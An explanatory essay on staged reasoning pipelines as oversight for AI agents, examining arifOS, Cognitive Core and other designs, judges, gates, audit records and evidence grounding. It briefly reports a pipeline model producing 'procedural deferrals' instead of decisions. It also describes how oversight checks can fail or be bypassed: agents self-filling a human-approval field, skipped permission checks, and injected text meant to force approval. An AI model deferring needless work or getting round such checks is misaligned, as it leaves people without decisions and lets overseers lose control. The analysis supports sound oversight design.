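# Staged reasoning pipelines for AI agents

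## What is a staged reasoning pipeline, and what would make it a form of oversight?

A staged reasoning pipeline divides an AI agent's work into named steps with separate jobs. One step reads the request, another fetches evidence, others handle reasoning, routing and memory, a judge examines the proposed answer, and a last step writes the record. The steps run in a controlled order and pass one another typed outputs, which have fixed fields that a program can check before the next step begins. People who build such systems often claim that the division makes an agent easier to supervise, because a person or a program can inspect the work and stop it between steps. Whether they are right depends on what each step receives and what it has the power to do.

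### Models, agents and loops

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, which normally stay fixed once people start using the model. Each time the model is used, in what is known as a call, it takes a prompt and returns text. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the surrounding software includes the earlier text in the new prompt.

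A tool call lets a model's text affect the world. The model outputs a request in an agreed format, such as a database query or an instruction to send an email, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. An agent is, roughly, a system in which a model uses tools to pursue a task over several steps.

People use the word "agent" to mean different things. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers first published in December 2024, usefully distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, code written in advance decides which model call or tool comes next. In an agent, the model directs its own process and tool use. Willison, in a short commentary also titled *Building effective agents*, praises the guide for this distinction and complains that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition.

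Anthropic describes the typical agent as a model using tools in a loop. The model reads the task, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it finishes or the software reaches a limit on the number of rounds. One model therefore interprets the request, decides when it has enough evidence, draws the conclusion and judges whether the conclusion is good enough to act on. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, objects to this design for decisions such as insurance appeals because the loop never separates the reasoning into operations that someone can inspect independently, so an auditor has to reconstruct the reasoning afterwards from prompts and outputs.

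The objection is a little too strong, because software around a loop can log every tool call, and Anthropic describes loops that pause for human feedback at checkpoints. But a staged pipeline adds boundaries that a bare loop lacks, such as one between gathering evidence and drawing a conclusion from it. At each boundary, a program requires a particular kind of output before the pipeline can continue.

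The order of the stages can vary from case to case. In one mode of Seck's system, Cognitive Core, a model picks most of the next steps, but fixed code still forces some, such as an adversarial challenge as soon as the system has drafted its decision. Cognitive Core and arifOS are among the better documented designs of this type.

Engineers also choose fixed steps for reasons that have little to do with supervision. In *Building an internal agent*, a writer at the company Imprint recalls being certain at first that a model with tools could handle workflows of any complexity. The writer still thinks this is possible but no longer thinks it is a good solution, because ordinary software solves some problems more simply, cheaply and quickly.

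A staged pipeline arranges model calls at run time and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) count this as an advantage in *AGENT GYM*. Their system applies corrections from human reviewers as rules outside the model, so the corrections take effect at once and anyone with the authority can edit or reverse them. But a pipeline cannot remove a misconception from a model, and if five stages call the same model, all five may have it.

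### What each stage should guarantee

Names differ from system to system, and few systems contain every stage. The jobs are recognisable all the same.

| Stage | Intended guarantee |
|---|---|
| Sensing | The system works on the request that the person actually made, and has on file who made it and what is at stake. |
| Evidence | Factual claims have grounding, meaning a source outside the model (a document, a database, a tool result) that supports them. |
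| Reasoning | The conclusion follows from the request and the evidence, by steps that someone else can examine. |
| Routing | Each case goes to the stage, model or level of review that fits its difficulty and its stakes. |
| Memory | Later steps receive what earlier steps established, complete and unaltered. |
| Judging | A wrong or forbidden proposal does not pass as an acceptable one. |
| Sealing | The verdict and its basis remain on record, in a form in which later changes show. |

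In the judging stage, a gate is a point that an action cannot pass unless a stated condition is met, such as the amount being below a limit. A hold is a verdict that suspends the action until a person decides.

A stage does not have to be a model call. A router can be one line of code that sends every claim above a certain sum to a senior reviewer, and code is probably better than a model for that job. The table lists what each stage is intended to do, and a stage labelled "verify" may not actually verify anything.

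### Where the pattern comes from

The oldest precursor of staged reasoning pipelines is the sense-plan-act cycle in robotics, in which a machine reads its sensors, computes a plan and then moves. Software has adopted the idea almost unchanged. AWS's *The agent function*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, places a loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting at the core of every software agent.

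That cycle explains why a machine's work falls into stages, but not why the stages would check one another. For that, Seck turns to Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations reach decisions. On Seck's reading of Simon, institutions treat gathering evidence, analysing it, verifying it and drawing it together as distinct processes, each with a defined output, so that somebody can check each one separately. In an office, the person who verifies a file is usually not the person who compiled it, so they have different habits and may even want to find fault. A pipeline that gives both jobs to one model keeps the stages separate but has no second party to check the work.

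The other precursors come from work on language models. Retrieval-augmented generation provided the evidence stage. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, so the model doesn't have to answer from its weights alone. Retrieval is now so common that Anthropic describes the basic building block of any agent as a language model with retrieval, tools and memory added.

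In ReAct, which Yao and colleagues published in 2022, the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls and reads each result before it continues. This is roughly the single loop described above. Seck's benchmark uses the name for a different method, a single call to Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash with the case and all the source documents already in the prompt and a full decision as the output. When Seck reports that his pipeline beat ReAct, he is therefore comparing it with one long prompt, and the result doesn't show how the pipeline would perform against an agent that looks things up.

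The practice of using models as judges came last, and Omran and colleagues trace it to Zheng and colleagues in 2023. One model grades an answer that another model produced, so researchers can evaluate thousands of answers without paying people to label them. Pipelines apply this research method to live decisions, where errors matter more. A wrong grade that would only slightly shift a benchmark average can release a payment if the pipeline has no other check.

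### Who builds such pipelines now

HiveMQ, a company whose platform carries data from industrial sensors, sells a staged reasoning pipeline as a product. HiveMQ's *Act*, the manual for an agent system in public preview, describes a repeating cycle of four stages: Sense, Reason, Actuate and Reflect. According to HiveMQ's *Sense Data*, the Sense stage collects sensor messages, database rows and responses from other software. HiveMQ's *Reason on Data* explains that the Reason stage then analyses the data, plans actions, applies safety rules to the plan and checks permissions, in that order. Customers may leave out any of these steps, or run all of them on fixed rules without a language model.

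Agent Gym, which Omran and colleagues built at Google Cloud, processes invoices in nine sequential stages: a classifier, a data extractor, four rounds of validation, a step that sorts line items into standard categories, a step that produces the decision, and an audit logger. A separate investigation agent then compares the result with a written book of business rules. If it finds a major violation, the process halts; otherwise a correction engine repairs known kinds of error.

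Amateurs have proposed staged pipelines too. In *Secure AI Guardrail Enforcement (SAGE) and the Revenant Alignment Governance Engine (RAGE)*, Fisher proposes wrapping model calls in what he calls a governed state machine, software that tracks the state of the task and logs every change to it. Ordinary tasks pass through steps that trim the context, refine the answer repeatedly and select the most coherent version. High-stakes tasks get an additional sceptical step that removes unsupported claims. Fisher's first worked example, a plain factual question, also gets the sceptical step, so the routing rule seems unsettled. The post appeared on the forum LessWrong with an automated notice rejecting it under a rule against text that language models wrote or edited.

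These cases show that the pattern appeals to very different builders, but they are poor evidence that it works. HiveMQ's pages are a manual. Omran and colleagues provide a working implementation and a test suite but report no accuracy figures. Fisher says he has completed no benchmarks.

### Four conditions for oversight

Dividing a task can improve the results for a reason unrelated to supervision. Anthropic recommends chains of model calls because each call then has an easier job, although the answer takes longer. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff, but the chain is still one system doing its work in smaller pieces. More pieces can even make a system harder to supervise. Anthropic warns that software frameworks for agents often add layers that obscure the underlying prompts and responses.

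Oversight requires a check, separate from the original decision, that can detect when the decision is wrong and change what happens next. Agents need this more than chatbots do. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) single out agents' ability to act, with direct effects on the systems around them, as a difference from earlier generative models.

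The yardstick from here on has four conditions. A stage amounts to oversight to the extent that

1. it sees the information it needs;
2. it errs differently from what it checks;
3. it can stop the action;
4. it leaves a record from which others can correct it.

This is a working test with no official standing. It overlaps with Casper and Mindermann's ten principles for managing agents, which include auditability, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. None of the ten is named after the second condition, although much of the trouble with model judges depends on whether it is met.

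For example, a sports club might require two signatures on any payment above $1,000. The treasurer prepares and signs a payment to a builder, and then a second member signs it. When is the second signature worth having?

The second member has to see more than the payment form. If the form gives only a name and a sum, he can confirm only that the treasurer filled it in properly. He needs to see the invoice and know whether the builder finished the roof. Pipelines can lose this kind of information through ordinary settings. By default, HiveMQ's Sense stage keeps only the latest message on each sensor channel and discards older readings from the same cycle. If a temperature spikes and falls back within one cycle, the safety rules in the Reason stage correctly evaluate a normal reading, and the spike goes unnoticed. The manual describes a setting that keeps the full series, but someone has to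 know to turn it on.

Now suppose the builder's invoice is a forgery with a fraudster's bank details on it, and the treasurer believed it. If the second member just reads the same invoice and believes it too, his signature adds no protection. But he would catch the fraud if he rang the builder on the number in last year's file, even if he were no cleverer than the treasurer.

Suppose 10 of the treasurer's 100 payments this year are wrong, and the second member always approves the good ones. If he misses one error in five, two bad payments go out. If he shares the treasurer's blind spots, he might miss eight of the ten, yet he would still be right about 92 of the 100 payments and seem careful. A more useful measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of actual errors that a judge lets through, which is 20 per cent in the first case and 80 per cent in the second. The underlying problem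 is called correlated errors, meaning that two models tend to be wrong on the same cases or in the same way. Seck cites a study of medical multi-agent systems by Gu and colleagues, covering 3,600 cases, in which one recurring failure was that agents with shared deficiencies confidently agreed on a wrong answer.

Asking the same model again is a weak remedy. When Agent Gym's investigation agent suspects a violation, it repeats the check twice and reports the violation only if all three runs agree. It does not repeat the check if the first run finds nothing. The repeats can therefore reduce false positives, as intended, but cannot catch anything the first run missed.

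The third condition depends on timing. The second member signs before the bank pays. If the club instead sent him the bank statement each month, he could be just as well informed and independent, but the money would already be gone. Seck makes the same distinction between systems in which people can override an output and systems in which certain actions cannot take place without human judgment. Casper and Mindermann recommend approval gates for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual.

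A gate can appear in a pipeline's configuration without blocking anything. In HiveMQ's Reason stage, when a safety rule rejects a plan, the platform discards the plan and skips the Actuate stage for that cycle. The permission check is less reliable because it depends on a field called "type". If the person setting it up leaves that field out, the platform skips the whole check without a warning. Anyone reading the configuration would still see a list of permitted actions and might reasonably assume that the platform enforced it.

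No check catches everything, and some mistakes will become silent errors, which are wrong decisions that take effect without anyone flagging them for review. The fourth condition, auditability, is the last chance to find them. Casper and Mindermann define it as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during the work and after it. Seck adds that the record should capture the reasoning as it happened, since a summary written later by the system may differ from it. His system links its entries in a hash chain so that later edits can be detected.

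A record must be protected from tampering, but it must also contain enough detail for someone to correct mistakes. Agent Gym keeps the agent's original output beside the corrected version, and stores each correction rule with the approver's name, the date and the cases it was meant for. An expert who finds a bad rule a year later can trace it and switch it off. The club's equivalent is a ledger with the invoice stapled to the page and a note of the phone call. If the ledger held only the word "approved" and two sets of initials, next year's auditor would know whom to ask but couldn't use it to find the forged invoice.

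## How does a request move through such a pipeline?

arifOS and Cognitive Core start from opposite ends. With arifOS, an outside agent does the work and comes to the pipeline for permission to act. Cognitive Core does the whole job itself, from fetching the file to drafting the decision, and suspends the case for a person when the reasoning looks shaky. The two systems therefore leave different decisions to code and to models.

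### arifOS: from session to receipt

Arif Fazil, an exploration geoscientist, designed arifOS and had AI agents write the code. The project's documentation for its November 2026 release compares the system to the permit office on an oil platform. The AI agent is like an engineer who may know which valve to open, but a separate office decides whether the work can go ahead, and the workshop unlocks the equipment only when the permit arrives.

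arifOS runs as a server. Agents reach it through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to language models, and each stage is a tool that the agent calls. The current map has eight stages, with three-digit numbers.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 000 Init | The agent's name and its intent | A session with a level of authority, which normally starts at "hold" |
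| 111 Observe | A question about the world | Evidence |
| 333 Think | The request and the evidence | Reasoning that ends in a proposal |
| 444 Route | The proposal | The stage or service that should handle it |
| 555 Memory | Something to store or look up | Stored context |
| 666 Judge | The proposed action in words, its tier, the session and the agent's name | A verdict, the evidence for it and the next safe action |
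| 777 Forge | An approved proposal | The action itself, through a separate program called A-FORGE |
| 999 Seal | The content to record, the session and an acknowledgement that the action is irreversible | A receipt in the project's ledger, VAULT999 |

The entries for observe, think, route and memory are inferred from the stage names, because the project publishes sample calls only for init, judge and seal.

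The sample session consists of only those three calls. The agent opens a session, goes straight to the judge and seals the result. The sample call to the judge has no field for evidence, and an agent that has looked nothing up can apparently request a verdict in the same way as one that has gathered evidence. The judge may well send such a proposal back, since one of its verdicts is for missing evidence, but then the protection comes from the judge rather than from the order of the stages.

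If an agent calls the judge without first opening a session, the server treats the agent as anonymous, allows it only to observe, and returns a hold.

### Seven verdicts and a refund

The judge has seven possible verdicts, which run from the strictest to the most permissive:

1. VOID: the action may not go ahead, and someone has to resolve the rule that blocks it.
2. HOLD_888: stop until the human with final authority, whom the project calls the sovereign, decides.
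3. HOLD: wait for a human decision.
4. SABAR, the Malay word for patience: wait for evidence and try again later.
5. PARTIAL: go ahead, with monitoring and a cooling period.
6. PROVISIONAL: go ahead until a set time, after which the permission lapses unless the judge looks at the case again.
7. SEAL: go ahead.

The SEAL verdict is easy to confuse with the seal stage, which only writes the record. If rules give different verdicts on the same proposal, the strictest verdict applies. The project never averages results across rules, so doing well on other rules cannot make up for one failure.

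arifOS comes with a demonstration program that runs six business requests past the judge. One is a refund fifty times larger than the permitted ceiling. The agent proposes the refund, the judge returns HOLD, and the refund waits for a person. If the verdict had been SEAL, A-FORGE would have been free to pay and the ledger would have gained a receipt. In the same demonstration, a request to read a customer's account data gets SEAL, and a request to delete an account along with its audit trail gets VOID. The program runs on its own and touches no real money, so it demonstrates the logic of the verdicts but not whether a live payment system would obey them.

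None of the project's thirteen published rules mentions an amount of money, so the hold on the refund seems to come from a separate spending limit. Code can check such a limit reliably if it has the right amount. In the sample call to the judge, the agent describes the proposed action in a sentence ("Delete the production audit table"). A judge that has only the agent's description can't verify it, so it doesn't meet the first condition for oversight, which is that a check has the information it needs.

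### Proposer, judge, executor, witness

The project divides the work into four separate roles. An agent proposes an action, arifOS judges it, A-FORGE executes it, and a program called FRAME observes what happened. arifOS never executes, A-FORGE never certifies its own work, and FRAME's output counts as evidence but never as a verdict.

An earlier table in arifOS listed what each part must never do. The judging server must never authorise itself. AAA, the control panel that displays the system's state, routes tasks and queues holds, must never issue verdicts. WEALTH, which calculates investment returns, must never allocate capital.

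This arrangement is sensible, and it helps most with the third condition, the power to stop an action, because the agent that requests the refund doesn't hold the credentials for the payment system. The executor can also check whether the agent has permission instead of relying on the agent's claim. In a test in late October 2026, A-FORGE's own gate rejected permission tokens that the testers had tampered with.

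The arrangement does much less to meet the second condition, that a check should make different mistakes from the thing it checks. Arif says that the agents he directs wrote the code and that he does not read it line by line. If those agents misunderstood a rule, the same misunderstanding could easily be in the judge, the executor and the witness, even though these are separate programs with separate duties.

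### What a year did to the stages

The stage names are not settled, although the numbers help make them look that way. ArifOS, the documentation for version 33.1.0 from November 2025, listed ten stages, and arifOS (2026), the documentation for version 49.0.1 from January, listed eleven. AAA MCP, the documentation for a related package, listed nine.

| Number | Version 33.1.0 | Version 49.0.1 | Current release |
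|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Void: reset humility | Init: load context and memory | Init: open a session |
| 111 | Sense: work out the user's intent and the stakes | Search: look things up outside the model | Observe |
| 222 | Reflect: bring in context and history | Think: analyse logically | none |
| 333 | Reason: structure the argument | Reason: build the argument | Think |
| 444 | Align: early check for obvious breaches | Align: check against all the rules | Route |
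| 555 | Empathize: detect fragility and risks to dignity | Empathy: analyse effects on those concerned | Memory |
| 666 | Bridge: adapt to culture and language | Bridge: combine human and AI contributions | Judge |
| 777 | Forge: write the final output | Reflect: keep lessons for later sessions | Forge: carry out the action |
| 888 | Judge | Judge | none |
| 889 | none | Proof: issue a cryptographic receipt | none |
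| 999 | Seal: log the verdict, then release or refuse the output | Vault: store memory | Seal: write the receipt |

The project's purpose seems to have changed from approving answers to approving actions, which is more useful if agents are going to issue refunds and delete accounts. Stage 666, which once adapted an answer to the reader's culture, now determines whether an agent may act. "Forge" used to mean polishing a text and now means doing something in the world.

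Version 33.1.0 had a stage for working out what the user wanted and how much was at stake, and according to its documentation, no stage could be skipped. But in the current sample session, the agent instead declares its own intent at the start and then skips four stages.

The meanings of the verdicts have also changed. SABAR first meant a five-step routine for refusing calmly, then a 72-hour cooling period after several failures, and now means waiting for evidence. PARTIAL used to mean publishing an answer with disclaimers and now means acting while being monitored. An auditor who finds SABAR in an old record needs to know which version produced it.

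### Thirteen floors and their numbers

The project calls its rules floors. Version 33.1.0 had eight and the current release has thirteen. Some are plain prohibitions, such as the one against an AI claiming to have a soul. Others have numerical thresholds:

- F2, truth: the probability that a claim is true must be at least 0.99.
- F3, tri-witness: a combined score for human, AI and "Earth" agreement must reach 0.75 at judgment and 0.95 for a SEAL verdict.
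- F4, clarity: an output must not increase entropy, written ΔS ≤ 0.
- F7, humility: uncertainty must lie between 0.03 and 0.05.
- F8, genius: complex actions need a score of at least 0.80.
- F12, resilience: the risk that an input contains injected instructions must stay below 0.85.

The project publishes no test of whether F2's probabilities are accurate, such as checking a few hundred claims scored at 0.99 to see whether about 99 in every 100 are true. In the sample code for version 33.1.0, the programmer types in "truth=0.99" by hand and passes it to the judge, along with made-up scores for stability and empathy. The judge then compares each number with its threshold. This comparison is deterministic, but it doesn't check whether the claim is true.

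Version 49.0.1 instead instructs the model to check whether it can verify the fact and whether its confidence is at least 99 per cent. If the model produces a confidence figure at all, that figure is its own rating of its answer.

The truth and humility floors also conflict. In version 33.1.0, the truth floor required at least 99 per cent confidence, which leaves at most 1 per cent doubt, but the humility floor required an admission of 3 to 5 per cent doubt. Version 49.0.1 made the conflict explicit by defining the humility number as one minus certainty, then gave an answer with "85% confidence" as an example that passes. Both thresholds can be met only if truth and certainty are measured separately, and nobody seems to have written down how to do that.

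Clarity has a similar problem. Version 49.0.1 defined ΔS as the uncertainty in the question minus the uncertainty in the answer, both in bits, and blocked any output with a negative ΔS. But its example of an approved output has a ΔS of −0.3, with the comment that entropy fell. The current release has reversed the sign in the rule. Anyone computing ΔS would have noticed the error, because half the verdicts would have been wrong.

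The empathy floor, F6, shows how a threshold can look more scientific than it is. The documentation for version 49.0.1 includes a short program that identifies everyone a decision affects, picks the weakest party, measures the effect on that party and passes the output if the score is at least 0.95. The final comparison is simple, but the first three steps are difficult, and the documentation doesn't show the functions that perform them.

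F12 is more plausible because the January version lists suspicious patterns, such as a request to ignore previous instructions or a command that deletes files, and a program can search for those without consulting a model. F13, the human veto, needs no score. F1 requires the sovereign's acknowledgement before an irreversible action, but in the sample call the agent fills in the acknowledgement field itself, and the project concedes that it has published nothing tying that field to a human signature.

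The project has at times claimed a better basis for its metrics. One version of arifOS describes them as "mathematically computed", and another describes the tri-witness scores as coming from real signals, with thresholds of 0.80 for reading, 0.90 for writing and 0.98 for critical actions. To assess these claims, a reader needs the signal and formula for each floor. The current documentation includes neither, although it refers to machine-readable files on where each floor's value comes from. An audit published by the project listed seven of the thirteen floors as unmeasured in October 2026.

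Some of arifOS's refusals come from fixed code and are marked in the output as involving no language model. Those refusals are probably the parts to rely on. The fractional scores need separate evidence before anyone treats them as measurements.

### Cognitive Core's nine operations

Seck tests Cognitive Core on appeals by patients whose health insurers have refused in advance to pay for a treatment. The system can overturn the refusal, uphold it, split the decision, or remand the case, which means sending a defective refusal notice back so the insurer can issue a proper one.

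The pipeline has nine operations, each with its own prompt and required output fields. Most of Seck's test cases followed the same 13-step path, which uses eight of the nine operations.

The pipeline begins by running the retrieve step four times to fetch the patient's clinical record and the relevant rules and guidelines. Software makes the tool calls, and a model then summarises the results. The classify step assigns the case to a category and must cite specific evidence. Seck sets the model's randomness to zero for this step so that repeated runs tend to agree. The investigate step runs three times, testing hypotheses against the evidence and listing what is missing. The verify step checks the case against each written rule separately and records any ambiguity as a possible violation.

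Deliberate combines all this, recommends an action and gives reasons for it. In the appeals set-up, Seck forbids it from answering that the case needs review. He found that without that instruction, the system under pressure produced "procedural deferrals" when it should have made decisions. Generate writes up the result as a document. Challenge criticizes it as an adversary would and reports whether it holds up. Govern then decides how much human review the case needs.

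Reflect, the ninth operation, reviews the reasoning so far instead of the case evidence. It recommends that the pipeline continue, revise or escalate. Sometimes it only helps fill gaps. In case G005, the model had fetched only the clinical record before it began to analyse the appeal. Reflect flagged the insurer's criteria as missing, and later flagged two other missing sources, so the run took 16 steps.

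The reflect stage is harder after a failed challenge, because language models often give way to confident pushback, whether or not the objection is sound. The stage is meant to determine whether the challenger found a real flaw or merely applied pressure. If the flaw is real, the case returns to the deliberate stage. Otherwise the original decision stands.

### Three kinds of signal, four tiers of review

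Many systems ask a model for a single confidence score. Seck replaces it with three layers of signals.

In the first layer, code counts items in each step's output. For the retrieve step, it divides the number of sources that returned data by the number requested, so three out of four gives 0.75. For the verify step, it divides the number of rules checked by the number that apply. For several other steps, it computes how often the text cites evidence.

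In the second layer, the model separately rates how sound its reasoning is and how clearly the evidence supports its conclusion. Seck gives these self-ratings 40 per cent of the weight. Six of the nine operations report them.

The third layer compares steps with one another. Code checks the whole case for six kinds of incoherence, and if it finds a critical one, it marks the conclusion as unwarranted regardless of the other scores.

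A model can inflate the first layer by asserting things, although Seck claims it cannot. The list of rules checked is a field in the model's own output, so a model that lists a rule without applying it still raises the count. Likewise, citing evidence raises an answer's citation rate even if the evidence doesn't support the answer. The counts are harder to inflate than a bare confidence score, and they do reveal when a source never loaded, but they can't show that the reasoning is right.

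Govern uses this accumulated record to place the case in one of four tiers. AUTO lets the decision take effect. SPOT_CHECK also lets it take effect, but adds the case to a queue, and people review a 10 per cent sample of that queue. GATE and HOLD both suspend the case until a reviewer with the right authority approves.

In his tables, Seck places one appeal, G004, in HOLD, the top tier. Its text contained an attempt to force approval, which a pattern scan is designed to catch. But in discussing the results he places the appeal under SPOT_CHECK, so it isn't entirely clear what happened to it.

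Govern can raise a case above its default tier but not lower it, and the tier then stays fixed. Code reliably suspends any case that govern marks GATE, but govern is a model call, so whether it marks the right cases depends largely on a model's judgment. In Seck's configuration, govern runs on the cheaper of two models, while challenge and verify run on the more capable one. A quality check in code provides some protection by comparing the computed scores with minimum values.

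### What code decides before the model is asked

Cognitive Core can follow a prewritten sequence of steps or let a model pick them. When a model picks, code decides some steps before the model can choose. It forces a challenge after generate, forces govern after the draft survives a challenge, and ends the run after govern. If the run reaches its maximum number of steps or repeats one operation too often, code either ends it or sends it to govern.

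These rules guarantee that an adversary challenges a draft before it can reach the govern stage by the usual route. Software enforces them, so persuasive text cannot override them. A model that chose its own steps might well skip the challenge when its confidence was high, and so let a confident error through.

The model chooses all other transitions. Its prompt contains a table of permitted next steps, which Seck counts among the constraints, but the table is an instruction that the model can fail to follow. By Seck's description, code forces the next step after a challenge only if the draft survives. If the challenge finds a serious weakness, the model chooses what to do about it, which contradicts his claim that the model never makes the decision after a challenge.

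### Case B001: two failed challenges

Case B001 is a request for neck surgery at two neighbouring levels of the spine. At the upper level, C5–C6, the patient has a large herniated disc, measurable nerve problems and a record of failed conservative treatment, so surgery there meets the criteria. At the lower level, C6–C7, the findings are mild and the symptoms may be going away. According to Seck's answer key, the correct decision is partial approval, for the upper level only.

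The pipeline fetched its sources, analysed them and correctly recommended a partial decision. The challenge step then rejected this draft, and the reflect step accepted the objection and sent the case back for revision. The second deliberation wrongly recommended overturning the refusal entirely. A second challenge rejected this answer too, and the reflect step recommended escalation. Because both drafts had failed their challenges, the govern step assigned the case to GATE, where it had to wait for a person.

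In B001, the internal checks turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, then caught the instability they had helped create. The reflect stage is meant to prevent such reversals. Seck reports that it did so in case E001, which has the same two-level structure, where the challenger attacked the split decision and reflect kept it. These two cases suggest that the guard works some of the time. The escalation matters more, because repeated changes of answer under challenge are a useful warning even when the system can't determine which answer is right. Because B001 was escalated, Seck's benchmark counts it as an error, but not a silent one.

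Once a case reaches GATE, code tracks it as it is suspended, assigned to a reviewer, and then approved, rejected or timed out. The case then resumes or terminates, and the code blocks any step outside the permitted order. Seck reports no actual review of B001, but he expects that two failed challenges would prompt someone to look closely at each level of the spine.

His account of the run is also inconsistent. The text gives 18 steps and a final answer of OVERTURN, but a table in the same paper gives 15 steps and PARTIAL. In both, the case goes to GATE. The count of 18 matches the steps described in the text, which are the standard 13 plus a reflection, a second deliberation, a second document, a second challenge and a final reflection. Fifteen steps are too few to include all of these if the run began in the standard way. The table probably describes a different run, which would mean the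 same system gave different answers to the same appeal. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility.

D001 raises a similar doubt. Seck cites it as a case where reflect resisted a challenge, but he also lists it among the cases that took the 13-step path, which has no reflect step.

### The two systems side by side

In the table below, "code" means a fixed program enforces the guarantee, "model" means the guarantee depends on what a language model writes, and "not stated" means arifOS's documentation names the stage without explaining how it works.

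| Stage | arifOS: guarantee claimed | Enforced by | Cognitive Core: guarantee claimed | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Init connects every judgment to a named agent with limited authority | Code, using a name and an intent that the agent supplies | Classify puts the case in a defined category and cites evidence | Model |
| Evidence | Observe supplies evidence, with labels for its type | Not stated | Retrieve consults the specified sources | Code makes the calls and counts the sources; a model summarises them |
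| Reasoning | Think has no specific guarantee | Not stated | Investigate and deliberate reach a conclusion with stated grounds | Model; code checks that the output has the required fields |
| Routing | Route has no specific guarantee | Not stated | Every draft meets a challenge, and every case gets a review tier | Code for the fixed transitions, a model for the rest |
| Memory | Memory has no specific guarantee | Not stated | Later steps receive the accumulated state of the case | Code |
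| Judging | One failed floor is enough to change the verdict | Code for the order of verdicts and for some floors; not stated for several scores | Verify, challenge and reflect catch weak decisions, and govern sends them to a person | Model for the judgments, code for the suspension |
| Acting | A-FORGE carries out only what has a permit | Code | A decision in GATE or HOLD has no effect without approval | Code |
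| Sealing | Later changes to a record can be detected | Code | Later changes to a record can be detected | Code |

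## What can the sensing and evidence stages guarantee?

The judge, the gates and any human reviewer mostly work from what the sensing and evidence stages pass on. If those two stages deliver the wrong material, the decision may be bad even when every later stage runs as designed. Builders often respond to this concern by calling their systems "grounded", but the word can refer to several different guarantees.

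*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions. In response to a question about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, the model wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had remained at about 91 per cent, and cited an article by its identifier in PubMed, a public index of medical research. The figure was roughly correct and the text named the right trial, but the identifier belongs to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine.

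### Six steps from request to evidence

Code can guarantee that the sensing stage, which reads the request, fills in every field of its record, and a login system can establish who the person is, but neither can show whether the stage understood the request. In the vaccine example, the question was about safety but the sentence was about efficacy. A written record of the question at least lets a later check compare the answer with it.

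The phrasing of a conversation can also change what a model does with the same evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) measured how often models abstained, or declined to answer. When an earlier assistant message confidently stated a claim, Google's model Gemma abstained 31.9 percentage points less often on neutral evidence. When a user insisted on the claim, OpenAI's gpt-oss abstained 41.3 points more often. The insistent message also asked the model to confirm the claim, so social pressure may not explain the increase. A sensing stage that passes on a neutral restatement of the question might reduce the effect of phrasing.

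Next, the pipeline has to determine which facts it needs. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) uses the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it requires three facts: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is in France. A program can guarantee that every question on a list gets a search, but not that the list is complete. Cognitive Core's retrieval score has this weakness because it covers only the sources that the pipeline requested.

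The pipeline then queries its sources. Code can confirm that the search ran and that it covered an approved collection. But *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) points out that a search by meaning always returns its closest matches, even when the collection doesn't contain the answer. A full page of results therefore doesn't show that the search found the answer.

The size of the collection being searched matters a lot. Pavlíček and colleagues used the same model to check 293 claims twice, once against small collections built from known evidence and once against full collections, which included some twenty million Wikipedia passages. With the small collections, a single search found everything needed for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. With the full collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and more elaborate search procedures, including an agent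 that chose its own searches, did not recover the loss. A demonstration on a small, curated set of documents is therefore a poor guide to how an evidence stage will perform in use.

Extraction comes next. A program can check that a passage appears word for word in its source, although a passage taken out of context can still mislead. Paraphrasing is much riskier. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source research systems that pass web material through several agents before writing a report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8 per cent of the verbatim snippets contained mistakes. When the same system summarised several documents together, 62.0 per cent of the sampled sentences contained mistakes, as did 70.8 per cent of those in the notes its researcher agent wrote from the summaries. About four-fifths of the mistakes in the notes were statements that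 the agent's inputs did not support, and the rest were citation errors. The researcher agent runs on a small model, which probably explains part of the difference.

Labelling a passage's origin is easy at retrieval, when code can attach an address and a date, but the label becomes less reliable once a model rewrites the text. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that many claims in chat answers were supported by a different page from the one cited beside them, or by a search result the answer never cited, so a reader who followed the citation would not have found the evidence.

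Finally, the evidence stage passes on its material in a packet. Code can guarantee that the packet has the right fields and stays within a size limit, but enforcing that limit can remove something important. Pavlíček and colleagues allowed eight passages per packet and repeated the selection after every search, so a newly found passage could displace one that the conclusion still needed. In the Acme case, the system might find that Alder is in France and drop the passage saying who founded the company.

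### Five properties of evidence

When someone describes a claim as grounded, they may mean any of the following:

1. The source exists.
2. The source is current.
3. The source supports the claim.
4. The evidence as a whole is sufficient for the conclusion.
5. The packet still contains any conflicting evidence that the search found.

The vaccine citation has only the first property for certain. Citing the right trial would support the 91 per cent figure, but the figure might still be out of date, since efficacy can change as a virus changes. A current efficacy figure would not be sufficient to answer a question about long-term safety. If another trial had found a much lower figure, the reader would need to see that result too.

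These properties also differ in how they can be checked. A program can test whether a link works, and it can compare dates if a person has set a maximum age. Checking support requires reading the source. Sufficiency is harder to check because the checker has to notice what is missing, and checking for conflicting evidence requires the passages that the selection step discarded.

### How often do cited sources support the claim?

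Fabricated sources are now a small share of citation errors, at least in biomedicine. Of 4,863 citations in Jeong's test, 0.7 per cent led nowhere. Among those that led to a paper, 15.9 per cent led to the wrong one according to one model used as a judge, and 10.6 per cent according to a model from a different family. By either estimate, a program that only tests whether citations resolve would miss most of the bad ones.

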